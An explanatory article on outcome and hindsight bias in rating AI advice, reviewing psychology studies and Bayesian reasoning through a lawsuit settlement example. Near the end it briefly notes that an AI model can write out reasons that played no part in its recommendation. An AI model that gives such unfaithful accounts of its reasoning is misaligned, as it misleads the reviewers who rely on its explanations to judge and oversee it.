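# Outcome bias when judging AI advice by how things turned out

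## Good advice, bad results and the part played by luck

Outcome bias is the tendency to let a result change how one rates a decision when the result adds no relevant information about the decision's quality. Psychologists have studied it in judgments of physicians, gamblers and company directors. It also arises in judgments of AI advice, which here includes recommendations, forecasts and choices that a system makes on a user's behalf. Advice of any quality can turn out well or badly, so the result alone is weak evidence of how good the advice was.

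A user who is suing a former business partner asks an AI adviser whether to settle. A settlement guarantees 60,000. A trial pays 100,000 if the user wins and nothing otherwise, and the chance of winning is 80% given everything anyone can know at that point. The adviser recommends the trial, which is worth 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000 on average, or 20,000 more than the settlement. Yet one in five users who follow this advice will end up with nothing after turning down 60,000.

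If the chance of winning were 40% and nothing else changed, the trial would be worth 40,000 on average, and an adviser that recommended it would be giving poor advice. Users who followed that advice would still win four times in ten. Trial and settlement are worth the same when the chance of winning is 60%. These figures leave out legal costs and assume the user cares only about the average sum.

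Users' immediate approval is easy to collect but is a poor guide to whether an AI adviser's answer will help them. On the day of the recommendation, they can tell whether the answer was clear and confident, but the results are months away. Automated graders have a related weakness. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which compared advisory systems on sequences of decisions about whether to intervene, an AI judge gave the top rank to the system with the worst outcome score. That system prescribed too much, but its answers were long and confident, and AI judges tend to reward both qualities. The finding supports the point about users only indirectly, because the judge was a model and the outcome score came from a reference standard inside the test rather than from real consequences. The paper recommends scoring outcomes as well as prose. Evaluators who do this with real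 users will find that luck affects every result they collect.

### Quality beforehand, result afterwards

The realized outcome is what happened after the adviser gave the advice, whether or not the user followed it. If the user ignores the adviser and settles, the realized outcome is 60,000, and the recommendation deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

Ex-ante quality is how good the advice was given the information, options, probabilities and stakes at the time. The usual way to make this exact is expected utility. For each option, list the possible results, multiply the probability of each by its utility (how much the user values it), and add up the products:

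EU(a) = Σᵢ p(xᵢ | a) × u(xᵢ)

Here *a* is an option, such as going to trial, and the *xᵢ* are its possible results. *p(xᵢ | a)* is the probability of a result if the user takes that option, judged on the information available at the time, and *u(xᵢ)* is the utility of that result. Good advice recommends the option with the highest expected utility, or one close to it. The formula does not include what happened later. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who made the same point in 1984 when he wrote that the verdict on a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

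The assumption about average sums matters because the user is the one who gains or loses. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving 100,000 has a utility of 1, a trial with an 80% chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.8. A user who needs 60,000 to keep a house might give the settlement a utility of 0.95. Recommending a trial would be poor advice for that user, even if the user went on to win.

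Luck is the part of a result that neither the adviser nor the user could have foreseen or controlled at the time. Users who go to trial with an 80% chance of winning 100,000 can expect 80,000 on average. A winner gets 20,000 more than that and a loser 80,000 less, and over many users these differences cancel out, because 0.8 × 20,000 equals 0.2 × 80,000. In his Amstat News column *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), the statistician Mark Otto compares the decision process to a model's prediction and luck to the residual, the gap between prediction and result. He adds that in life it is much harder to tell which is which. One reason is that the gap also contains the adviser's mistakes. Suppose the adviser overlooked a clause in the contract, and a careful reading would have put the chance at 60%. If the user loses, they end up 80,000 below the predicted average, with 20,000 of that shortfall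 due to the bad estimate and 60,000 due to luck.

Advice can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four combinations. The table lists them under Otto's names, with the figures from the settlement case.

| | User wins 100,000 | User ends with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice (trial at 80%) | Deserved win: 80 users in 100 | Bad beat: 20 users in 100 |
| Poor advice (trial at 40%) | Dumb luck: 40 users in 100 | Just deserts: 60 users in 100 |

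Otto writes that most people read such a table by column, starting from the result, while a decision analyst reads it by row. Poker players call reading by column "resulting". Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people are rewarded before anyone notices that the process was flawed, and they then repeat the mistake.

Sorting a real case into one of these cells can be hard. Otto recalls a team of waterfowl managers whose model prescribed a liberal hunting season in a dry year with few ducks. The team adopted the prescription, partly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system, and later learned that none of the regulators had used the full season. He still asks whether the decision was good or merely lucky. The question is harder to answer because the ducks never faced the policy the model had prescribed. The same problem arises with AI advice when users follow only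 part of it.

### Who knew what

A result can be proper evidence about advice, depending on what the judge already knows. Baron and Hershey divide information about possible results and their probabilities by who holds it. Actor Information is what the adviser had and the judge lacks, such as a witness statement that the AI system read and a reviewer never saw. The judge's own information is what only the judge has, above all the verdict. Joint Information is what both have, such as the sums at stake, or the 80% estimate if the adviser wrote it down. The judge and the decision maker may also be the same person at different times, as when a user looks back on a choice.

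A reviewer who doesn't know what the adviser knew can reasonably treat a lost trial as a sign that the chances were worse than the adviser thought, and lower the rating a little, as Bayesian updating would require. Baron and Hershey accept this use of results and consider it most useful when the adviser has a lot of private information, especially if the adviser has a motive to deceive the reviewer about it.

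A reviewer who already has everything relevant, including the correct probability, learns nothing about the advice from the outcome. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of cards. Someone who knows nothing about a deck learns about its share of red cards by drawing from it, but someone who knows that it is an ordinary deck, and puts each card back, learns nothing from another draw. If a fully informed reviewer knows that the chance of winning was 80%, and the verdict still changes their rating of the advice, that is outcome bias in the strict sense. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to detect it by giving people the probabilities along with the result.

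In ordinary speech, "decision" can mean the whole event, including the result. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, point out that a diner can naturally say it was "a good decision to have the fish" because the fish was delicious. The diner is making no error, but an evaluator who asks users whether they got good advice may collect answers of this kind and mistake them for judgments of how good the advice was given what was known at the time.

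### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias leads people who know a result to think it was more predictable than it was, as when someone says "that case was always going to lose." Someone who accepts that the odds were fine but still calls the advice bad because of the result is showing outcome bias.

The classic experiments date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes them. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event with four possible endings. One passage concerned the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as the true one, so three of the four groups got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

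The Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while the group that read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21.3% and 38.4%, and both versions of a stalemate were also rated more probable by the groups that read them. The four After groups' probabilities for the endings they had read added up to about 171%, while the Before group's probabilities for the same four endings had to add up to 100%. Across all the events Fischhoff tested, people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average and 23.4 at most. The relative increase was largest for improbable endings.

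The ending readers believed also changed how they weighed the evidence. They rated the relevance of the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Readers who knew of no ending gave it 4.28, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

None of this is necessarily an error, because an ending can teach people about the situation that produced it. But Fischhoff's follow-up experiments make that defence hard to sustain, because people could not set aside the ending they knew or see that it had changed their judgement. When he asked a new set of students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had said, their guesses were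 8.7 points too high.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures are described so similarly that they may rest on the same data. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and put the pooled effect at 0.12. Two meta-analyses of the wider literature found average effects of 0.35 and 0.39. The bias is probably real, but its size in any one setting is hard to predict. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct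 their earlier perspective might reduce it.

### How the two biases add up

In Baron and Hershey's scheme, a result can affect how people rate a decision in two ways. It can change the rating directly, which is outcome bias. It can also change how likely people think the result was, which is hindsight bias, and that judgment then affects the rating.

If the user in the settlement case loses at trial and a reviewer's memory of the odds shifts by Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points, the reviewer remembers the 80% chance of winning as about 69%. The trial still looks better than the settlement, but its margin shrinks from 20,000 to about 9,000. With Fischhoff's largest shift, the remembered chance falls to about 57%, below the 60% needed to justify a trial, so sound advice looks like a miscalculation. Outcome bias can then lower the rating further, and it can lower the rating even when the reviewer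 has the original 80% in writing.

Professionals are susceptible to both hindsight bias and outcome bias. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) gave 633 insolvency specialists, most of them lawyers, a case about a chief executive's plan to rescue a failing company. About half were also told that the company had gone bankrupt, and were instructed to disregard this when estimating how likely bankruptcy had been. Their estimates averaged 52.1%, against 48.5% among those who did not know the outcome. They also rated the plan much more harshly, at 6.19 rather than 4.83 on an 11-point scale where higher is worse. The likelihood estimate shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation and the rating by about two-thirds. Some of the harsher rating may be justified, since the case did not specify the probability of bankruptcy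 and a failure is some evidence about an untested plan. But the small change in estimated likelihood is unlikely to account for the much larger change in the rating.

Other studies also find that outcomes affect ratings of a decision more directly than by making the outcome seem foreseeable. About two weeks after the 2012 Olympics, Blank and colleagues asked people in Britain and Germany about the earlier decision to give the Games to London. Respondents rated the decision more highly the more successful they thought the Games had been and, separately and more weakly, the more foreseeable they thought a success was. The data are correlational, and people who had favoured London from the start may have enjoyed the Games more. In a 2018 conference poster, *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues reanalysed experiments that varied the ending. Judged likelihood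 explained none of the effect on ratings of the decision in a scenario about a couple who invest their life savings, and a small part of it in one about a gun-control law. They also cite a study of negligence judgments in a murder case where foreseeability explained part of the effect, so the balance may depend on whether people are rating a choice or assigning blame. When people rate advice, keeping the adviser's original estimate and showing it to them probably addresses only hindsight bias, the smaller of the two biases.

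## Experiments that isolate outcome bias

In an experiment on outcome bias, the judge must know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey pointed out that some earlier studies had not ensured this. In 1981, for example, Mitchell and Kalb asked nurses to judge a colleague who had done something careless, such as leaving a bed rail down, and found that judgments of responsibility depended on whether the patient came to harm. But a fall suggests that the patient was restless, which the nurse on duty might have known. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, since people can reasonably want a harsher punishment for a mistake that does more harm.

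Baron and Hershey therefore gave participants all the relevant information the decision maker had. In most of their studies, they also asked about the quality of the thinking behind the decision rather than blame.

### Surgery with an 8% risk of death

In the first of their five studies, 20 undergraduates each rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Baron and Hershey chose that figure after pilot tests to make the decision look difficult. The man's physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds. The matching case is identical except that the man dies.

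On average, participants rated the physician's decision 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average rating was 0.70 higher after a success. Participants rated the decision higher after a success in 44.3% of comparisons and higher after a failure in 9.3%. In the other 46.4% they gave the same rating twice, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The design probably made the bias look smaller than it would be among people who see only one result.

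A participant might still suspect that the physician knew more than was in the questionnaire. That suspicion makes less sense when the patient makes the decision, and the gap in those cases was smaller (0.48) but still present.

The second study used a finer scale, from −30 to 30, and 41 new participants. They rated a physician's decision to operate about 5 points higher after a success, and a patient's decision about 4 points higher. Baron and Hershey also added a case where a physician decides against an X-ray for a woman with a 5% chance of cancer. She and the physician have agreed to treat her immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. The X-ray detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients, so even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%. Since the X-ray could not change the treatment, skipping it was correct. Participants nonetheless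 rated this decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer. They rated a physician who ordered the useless X-ray positively, whatever the outcome. People who judge advice can therefore misjudge its merits, and knowing the outcome can make their judgment worse.

### Gambles, and the option not taken

Baron and Hershey's third study used gambles for money instead of medical decisions. They told the 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble, so that nobody would think the decision maker had inside knowledge. In one set of cases, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a 60-point scale, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across the four sets of gambles, ratings averaged 9.9 points higher after a win than after a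 loss.

The man also learned what would have happened if he had chosen differently. When he took the certain 200 dollars and the gamble would have lost, participants rated his decision at 15.1. When the gamble would have won, they rated it at 9.3, although he received 200 dollars either way. On average, the result of the option not taken changed ratings by 5.0 points, about half the effect of the money actually won or lost. Someone who settles a lawsuit rarely finds out what a court would have decided, but an investor can easily look up the price of a share that an adviser warned against, and may blame the adviser for a missed gain.

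### Predicted competence and trust

A rating of a past decision might be harmless if people ignored it when choosing whom to rely on next. To test this, the fourth study had participants predict the physician's future competence as a decision maker, from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent), as if prospective patients would use the predictions. Baron and Hershey told participants that hospital staff performed the operations and that the physician had no say in who operated. A death was therefore not evidence of the physician's surgical skill, which people in a pilot study had given as a reason for counting the result.

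Predicted competence was still 3.4 points higher after good results. In 62% of pairs the two predictions were identical, but when they differed, participants favoured the successful physician more than twice as often as the unsuccessful one. The effect is small but notable, because Baron and Hershey had excluded the predictions of everyone who thought that results should count or was unsure. People whose ratings of the decision depended most on the result also tended to show the largest effect on predicted competence, with a correlation of 0.85.

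The fifth study measured trust more directly, among 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. Each imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. The other student chose one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Participants then said whether they would let this student make two more choices for them, under terms ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. They had answered the same questions before hearing how the student had chosen.

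If every mix of red and black is equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance that its next card will be red from 50% to about 67%, and drawing a black card lowers it to about 33%. A student who starts with the mystery deck should therefore stay with it after a win and switch to the ordinary deck after a loss. In the experiment, both the winner and the loser switched, so the loser made the better decision. When the ordinary deck came first, the student learned nothing from its card, so the winner and loser reasoned equally well.

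| First deck and result | Second choice | More willing to let the student decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, won both times | Worse | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, lost both times | Better | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, won both times | Same quality as loser's | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, lost both times | Same quality as winner's | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Participants trusted winners more and losers less in both versions, even where the loser had chosen better. Each participant saw only one result, which also avoids the concern that showing people the same case with both results suggests to them that the result ought to matter. But only a few participants mentioned that the student could learn from the mystery deck. Most probably never noticed that the loser's reasoning was better, so the study does not show that people prefer a lucky adviser to one whose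 reasoning they recognise as better.

### Do people think results should count?

Baron and Hershey's participants mostly agreed with decision analysts that results are irrelevant. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in the first study whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the ratings of those seven still depended on the results. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet each had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points on average. In the fourth study, 25 of 33 people said that results should be used neither to rate the decision nor to predict competence. Many then admitted that results had probably influenced them anyway.

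A much larger replication found the same bias but a very different opinion about it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) recruited 692 people online and preregistered the main hypotheses and exclusion rules. They used only the heart operation. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. On the original scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

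The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in 1988. Part of the increase may have come from showing each person only one result, so that they couldn't repeat an earlier answer. Participants also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they rated the decision, which drew attention to the result and may have widened the gap. The effect sizes are also hard to compare directly because the two designs differ.

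When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether results should be taken into account, the average answer in each group was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said results should not count. Even they gave ratings 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, although with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

The results may differ from those of the 1988 study because the participants and what they saw were different. Baron and Hershey's students rated many pairs of cases that differed only in the result, which makes the principle easy to spot. The online participants read one story with one ending and answered the question about principle after giving their rating, so some may have been defending that rating. Some may also have used "decision" in the everyday sense that includes how things turned out. The newer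 finding is probably the safer guide for anyone collecting ratings of advice from the public, since many raters will count the result deliberately and see nothing wrong with doing so.

The replication also suggests that people judge those who decide for others more severely than those who decide for themselves. After a success, participants rated physicians and patients almost the same (1.81 and 1.76). After a failure, they gave the physician 0.45 and the patient 0.90. Some of this difference may be due to concerns about consent rather than to luck. When asked to explain their ratings, 29 people who read about the physician's failure raised ethical concerns, compared with 16 who read about the physician's success and three in the two patient groups combined. Most of these concerns were that the patient should have made the decision. An AI system that acts on a user's behalf is in a similar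 position to the physician and may face the same objection when things go wrong.

### Why results affect the ratings

Baron and Hershey considered several explanations, including salience, the idea that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death can seem a stronger reason against operating, even to someone trying to look at the decision afresh. To test this, they asked participants in the second and third studies how important various arguments were. When a physician had chosen surgery, participants gave more weight to the arguments in its favour after a success than after a death. The same happened with gambles that the decision maker had taken. But Baron and Hershey found no reliable shift for patients' decisions, diagnostic tests or gambles not taken, even though all three showed outcome bias, so salience can be only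 part of the explanation.

Another explanation is that people overextend a useful rule. They may learn to treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, and then keep doing so even when they already have all the relevant facts. Some participants who defended judging decisions by their results stated the rule in general terms, but none of the five studies varied how strongly people held it, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

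Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others credited physicians with an intuition that statistics leave out. Someone who thinks luck lasts would have reason to trust a lucky decision maker again, which fits the results for predicted competence and the card decks. Baron and Hershey included the idea for completeness and did not test it directly.

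They also acknowledged that participants might not believe what they were told about the decision maker's knowledge. Such doubt would explain some of the bias in the surgery cases, where participants could naturally assume that the physician had noticed something else about the patient. This explanation is less convincing for a roulette wheel or an ordinary deck whose cards both students have counted.

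Aiyer and colleagues tested three further possible explanations for the bias. Participants held decision makers somewhat more responsible for successes than for failures (6.0 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale), the opposite of what a simple account based on blame would predict. Neither responsibility nor participants' views on whether results should count explained the difference in ratings. Participants who read about a success were more inclined to think that most people would choose the operation, and this accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. That analysis was exploratory, and participants may just as well have first decided that the choice was good and then inferred that others would make it.

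### Pilots and physicians

Experience does not appear to remove the bias. Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, asked 60 instrument-rated pilots to judge decisions made by fictional pilots. In one of the four scenarios, a crew continues an approach although the weather radar shows heavy rain, and the flight either lands safely or meets a downdraft and has to perform an escape manoeuvre (Dolan, 2024, *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*). When the outcome was good, pilots rated the decision as better and less risky, and thought they would have been more likely to do the same. The effect was similar in pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command and in those with fewer.

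The British Psychological Society describes the same pattern in an earlier study by Walmsley and Gilbey. In that study, pilots judged decisions more harshly when a flight ended in a crash, even though the information available before take-off was identical. The expert pilots did no better than the others.

These studies are more realistic than Baron and Hershey's but isolate the bias less well. A weather scenario does not have fixed odds the way a roulette wheel does, and a downdraft is some evidence that the rain was dangerous. The change in the pilots' risk ratings suggests that hindsight bias, or a reasonable inference about the weather, contributed to the effect.

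The best-known study of physicians has a similar limitation. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. Then 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

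Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient was harmed to some degree, so the study didn't test how reviewers would rate the same care after a good outcome. Some reviewers may also have switched to "impossible to judge" rather than rating the care inappropriate. Still, a shift of about 30 points among specialists reviewing their own field is large enough to matter when reviewers use case records to decide who was at fault.

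### Coaches after narrow wins and losses

Researchers can use professional sport to look for outcome bias in real, high-stakes decisions. The score margin measures how well a team played, and a team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one. A coach who learns sensibly from the margin should therefore respond to a one-point win and a one-point loss in nearly the same way.

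Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, turned this into a model. A coach has two game plans and is unsure which one suits the team. After each game, the coach updates the odds that the current plan is the right one:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this margin if the plan is right ÷ probability of this margin if it is wrong)

An unbiased coach judges the current plan by the margin without adjusting further for the result, because the margin already contains everything the win or loss could reveal. A biased coach counts the result a second time, multiplying the odds in favour of the plan by some factor *k* greater than 1 after a win and dividing them by *k* after a loss. Suppose the correct odds after a very close game are 1.2 to 1 in favour of the plan, a probability of about 55%. An unbiased coach keeps the plan whether the team won or lost. With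 a *k* of 1.5, the biased coach's odds become 1.8 to 1 after a narrow win and 0.8 to 1 after a narrow loss, so this coach keeps the plan after the win and abandons it after the loss. Both coaches would probably switch after a heavy defeat, so the bias should appear as a jump in how often coaches keep their plans at the point where a loss turns into a win.

Lefgren and colleagues compared how coaches changed strategy after narrow wins and narrow losses in 5,661 American football games over 25 seasons, measuring strategy by the share of passing plays. Coaches changed their strategy less after narrow wins. They reacted as strongly to expected results as to surprises, although expected results give little new information. They also changed their attacking strategy in response to their defence's performance.

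The 2015 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* reports similar behaviour in professional basketball. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price writes that across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that won by a point and teams that lost by a point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five after.

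Free throws provide a further test, because a coach has almost no influence over how accurately the opponents shoot them. Their accuracy affects the final score but is almost unrelated to the margin that betting markets predict, which suggests that nobody can foresee it. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach became about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game, a small response to something very close to pure luck.

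*Replication* (Meier, Flepp and Franck, 2023) found the same pattern again in men's professional basketball, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some instances it has weakened over time. According to BYU News, the economists who ran the original study estimate that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season.

We cannot tell from these data what coaches believe. Owners dismiss coaches for losing, so a coach who knows that a narrow defeat was bad luck may still change the line-up to be seen doing something. In that case the owners are the ones with outcome bias, and the coach is responding sensibly to it. A laboratory study that Lefgren and colleagues describe avoids this problem. Ratner and Herbst (2005) let students choose between two investments, and most picked the one with the clearly higher expected return.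 When the students chose again, 23% of those whose first investment had done badly switched to the inferior option, compared with 2% of those whose investment had done well. Bad luck can therefore drive people away from a good choice even when no employer is judging them.

### Reducing the bias

There is only weak evidence that telling people to ignore results reduces outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants showed the bias even when they agreed that results should not count, as did the 44 people in the replication who said the same. Brownback and Kuhn, who study how people infer effort from results, report that people are consistently unable to ignore luck even when they have a perfect signal to use instead.

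Other ways of reducing the bias may work better in particular settings. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997), judges who knew of a bad result rated the auditors' performance less favourably than judges who knew no result, but one of the methods tested brought their ratings to about the same level. However, *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, lists how to reduce the bias effectively as one of the field's unanswered questions.

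Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found that comparing cases side by side made the bias worse. They had expected it to help, since comparison should make the quality of each decision easier to see. Their participants judged someone who had meant to be fair but produced a bad result, someone who had acted selfishly but produced a good one, or both. Those who saw both gave more weight to the results than those who saw only one. The same thing happened when participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers.

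The data in other papers by co-author Francesca Gino have been questioned, so it matters who handled the data in this one. On Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in her joint papers came from, her three co-authors state that she did not collect the data for any of the five experiments. Zhang adds that only Sezer and Zhang had access to the data files.

The finding seems to conflict with Baron and Hershey's first study, where seeing both versions of a case led many people to rate them the same, but the comparisons differed. Baron and Hershey's participants saw one decision with two different results, which makes any inconsistency obvious. Sezer and colleagues showed participants two people, one with better intentions and the other with better results, and the difference in results may have been easier to see than the difference in intentions. Choosing between two AI advisers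 from a few cases is more like the second comparison, because the advisers differ in both their reasoning and their luck.

People making these comparisons showed less bias when Sezer and colleagues drew their attention to the intentions before revealing the results. Baron and Hershey similarly suggested re-analysing a decision that has gone wrong from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. For AI advice, short of hiding the result altogether, this would mean having reviewers work through the options, probabilities and stakes before they find out what happened.

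## What a single result can tell about an adviser

A reviewer who has worked through the options, probabilities and stakes may still be unsure whether the advice was good. The adviser may have had documents the reviewer never saw, or the reviewer may not trust their own estimate of the odds. Learning the result can then help the reviewer judge the advice, even though the result has no effect on how good the advice was. People easily confuse these two claims, and much of the argument about outcome bias depends on distinguishing them.

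### Why a result cannot change the quality of advice

The argument that results are irrelevant to quality has two premises:

1. The quality of advice depends only on the information, options, probabilities and stakes at the time the adviser gives it.
2. The result is not among these things, because it comes later.

The result cannot make the advice better or worse. If two users get the same recommendation on the same facts, and one wins in court while the other loses, both got equally good advice.

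Few people would dispute that the result is known only after the decision. Baron and Hershey mention one exception, a clairvoyant decision maker, who could have used the result to choose better. Objections are usually to the claim that a decision's quality depends only on the information available at the time. Baron and Hershey defend this claim by pointing out that later information plays no direct role in the advice one might give a decision maker beforehand. An adviser cannot follow a standard that depends on something nobody can yet know.

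Losing a trial does not make the recommendation to go to trial any worse, but it can give a reviewer reason to think the recommendation was poor all along. In the same way, a blood test can change what a physician believes about an infection without changing whether the patient has one. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space-shuttle accident, after which someone who knows nothing else about the launch can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody made a bad decision.

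### How far one verdict should move a reviewer

In the settlement case, good advice sends users to trial with an 80% chance of winning, and poor advice sends them with a 40% chance. Suppose a reviewer knows that the adviser's recommendations to go to trial are of these two kinds, in equal numbers, but can't tell which kind this one is. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the verdict:

odds of good advice afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of this result under good advice ÷ probability of this result under poor advice)

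The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For a win it is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so even odds become 2 to 1, and the probability that the advice was good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For a loss it is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3, so even odds become 1 to 3, and the probability falls to 1/4. A loss changes the reviewer's estimate more than a win does because good advice leads to a loss less often (0.2) than poor advice leads to a win (0.4).

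The same verdict should leave reviewers with different opinions if they started with different ones.

| Probability of good advice beforehand | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% |

Even after a loss, a reviewer with good reason to trust the adviser should therefore think the advice was probably good. A single result is also weaker evidence when good and poor advice have similar chances of winning. If good advice meant a 65% chance of winning and poor advice 55%, a win would raise the probability that the advice was good from 50% to only 54%, and a loss would lower it to 44%.

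Once the reviewer learns that the chance of winning was 80%, the verdict is no further evidence of whether going to trial was the better choice. It also can't show whether the adviser worked out the odds or guessed, because users win 80% of the time in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1.

The result also doesn't show whether the adviser considered the user's needs. Recommending a trial was poor advice for the user who needed 60,000 to keep a house, but that user wins as often as one who can afford the risk. Baron and Hershey make the related point that a result carries no information about the decision maker's utilities.

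Outcome bias here means any change in the rating beyond what the likelihood ratio supports. If a reviewer goes from 50% to 10% after a loss, the evidence justifies 25 points of that drop and the other 15 are bias. The reviewer treated a loss as nine times as probable under poor advice as under good advice, when it is only three times as probable. Blank and colleagues describe a similar standard, under which the effect of a result is a bias to the degree that people give the result too much weight relative to other information about the decision. A reviewer who stays at 50% after the loss also makes a mistake, because the loss is evidence. The accounting review *The outcome effect* asks how evaluators can use the relevant information in results without misusing it.

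In practice, reviewers rarely know the likelihood ratio, so nobody can say exactly how much of a change in rating is bias. Experiments that state the odds avoid this problem because the outcome then justifies no change in rating. Other findings are harder to interpret. Zakay found in 1984 that managers count good outcomes among their criteria for judging other managers' decisions, but Baron and Hershey thought this perfectly reasonable when the decision maker knew things the judge did not.

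The same issue led to a dispute in print. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on this kind of judgment for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply with the same main title, objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. Here, that fallacy would be to reason that poor advice usually leads to a loss and this user lost, so the advice was probably poor. That conclusion can be wrong even when poor advice leads to a loss 60% of the time, as in the table. A reviewer who was at first 90% sure the advice was good should put the probability that it was poor at only 25% after a loss. A loss does make poor advice more probable than it was before, as long as losses are more common after poor advice than after good advice. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without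 deciding whether it is a bias, and the calculation is consistent with that.

People can also learn about the world from a result, rather than about the adviser. A lost case may show that courts have become less sympathetic to claims of this kind. The adviser should then give the next user a lower estimate, even if nobody could have known this earlier and the original advice was good. Baron and Hershey note that results can be used this way only across a series of similar decisions. This is why it made sense in their card study to switch away from the mystery deck after a loss.

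### Private information, hidden reasons and bad motives

Suppose an AI system recommended going to trial partly because of a witness statement that the reviewer has never seen, and the reviewer lowers the rating from 50% to 25% after a loss. If the reviewer then reads the statement and finds that it did support an 80% chance of winning, the rating should go back up, with no deduction left for the loss, because the verdict was useful only as a substitute for the statement.

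A court judgment also usually explains why one side won, and a reviewer who records only "lost" misses that information. If the user lost because of a clause that was in the contract from the start, the adviser probably overlooked it or misjudged its importance. If the user lost because a reliable witness unexpectedly changed their story, the loss is much weaker evidence of poor advice.

An AI model can write out reasons that played no part in producing its recommendation. Whether reviewers should then rely on results instead depends on what they are unsure about. If a reviewer has independently established that the chance of winning the case was 80%, the recommendation was good whatever the model's real reasons were, and the reviewer can learn nothing about those reasons from the verdict.

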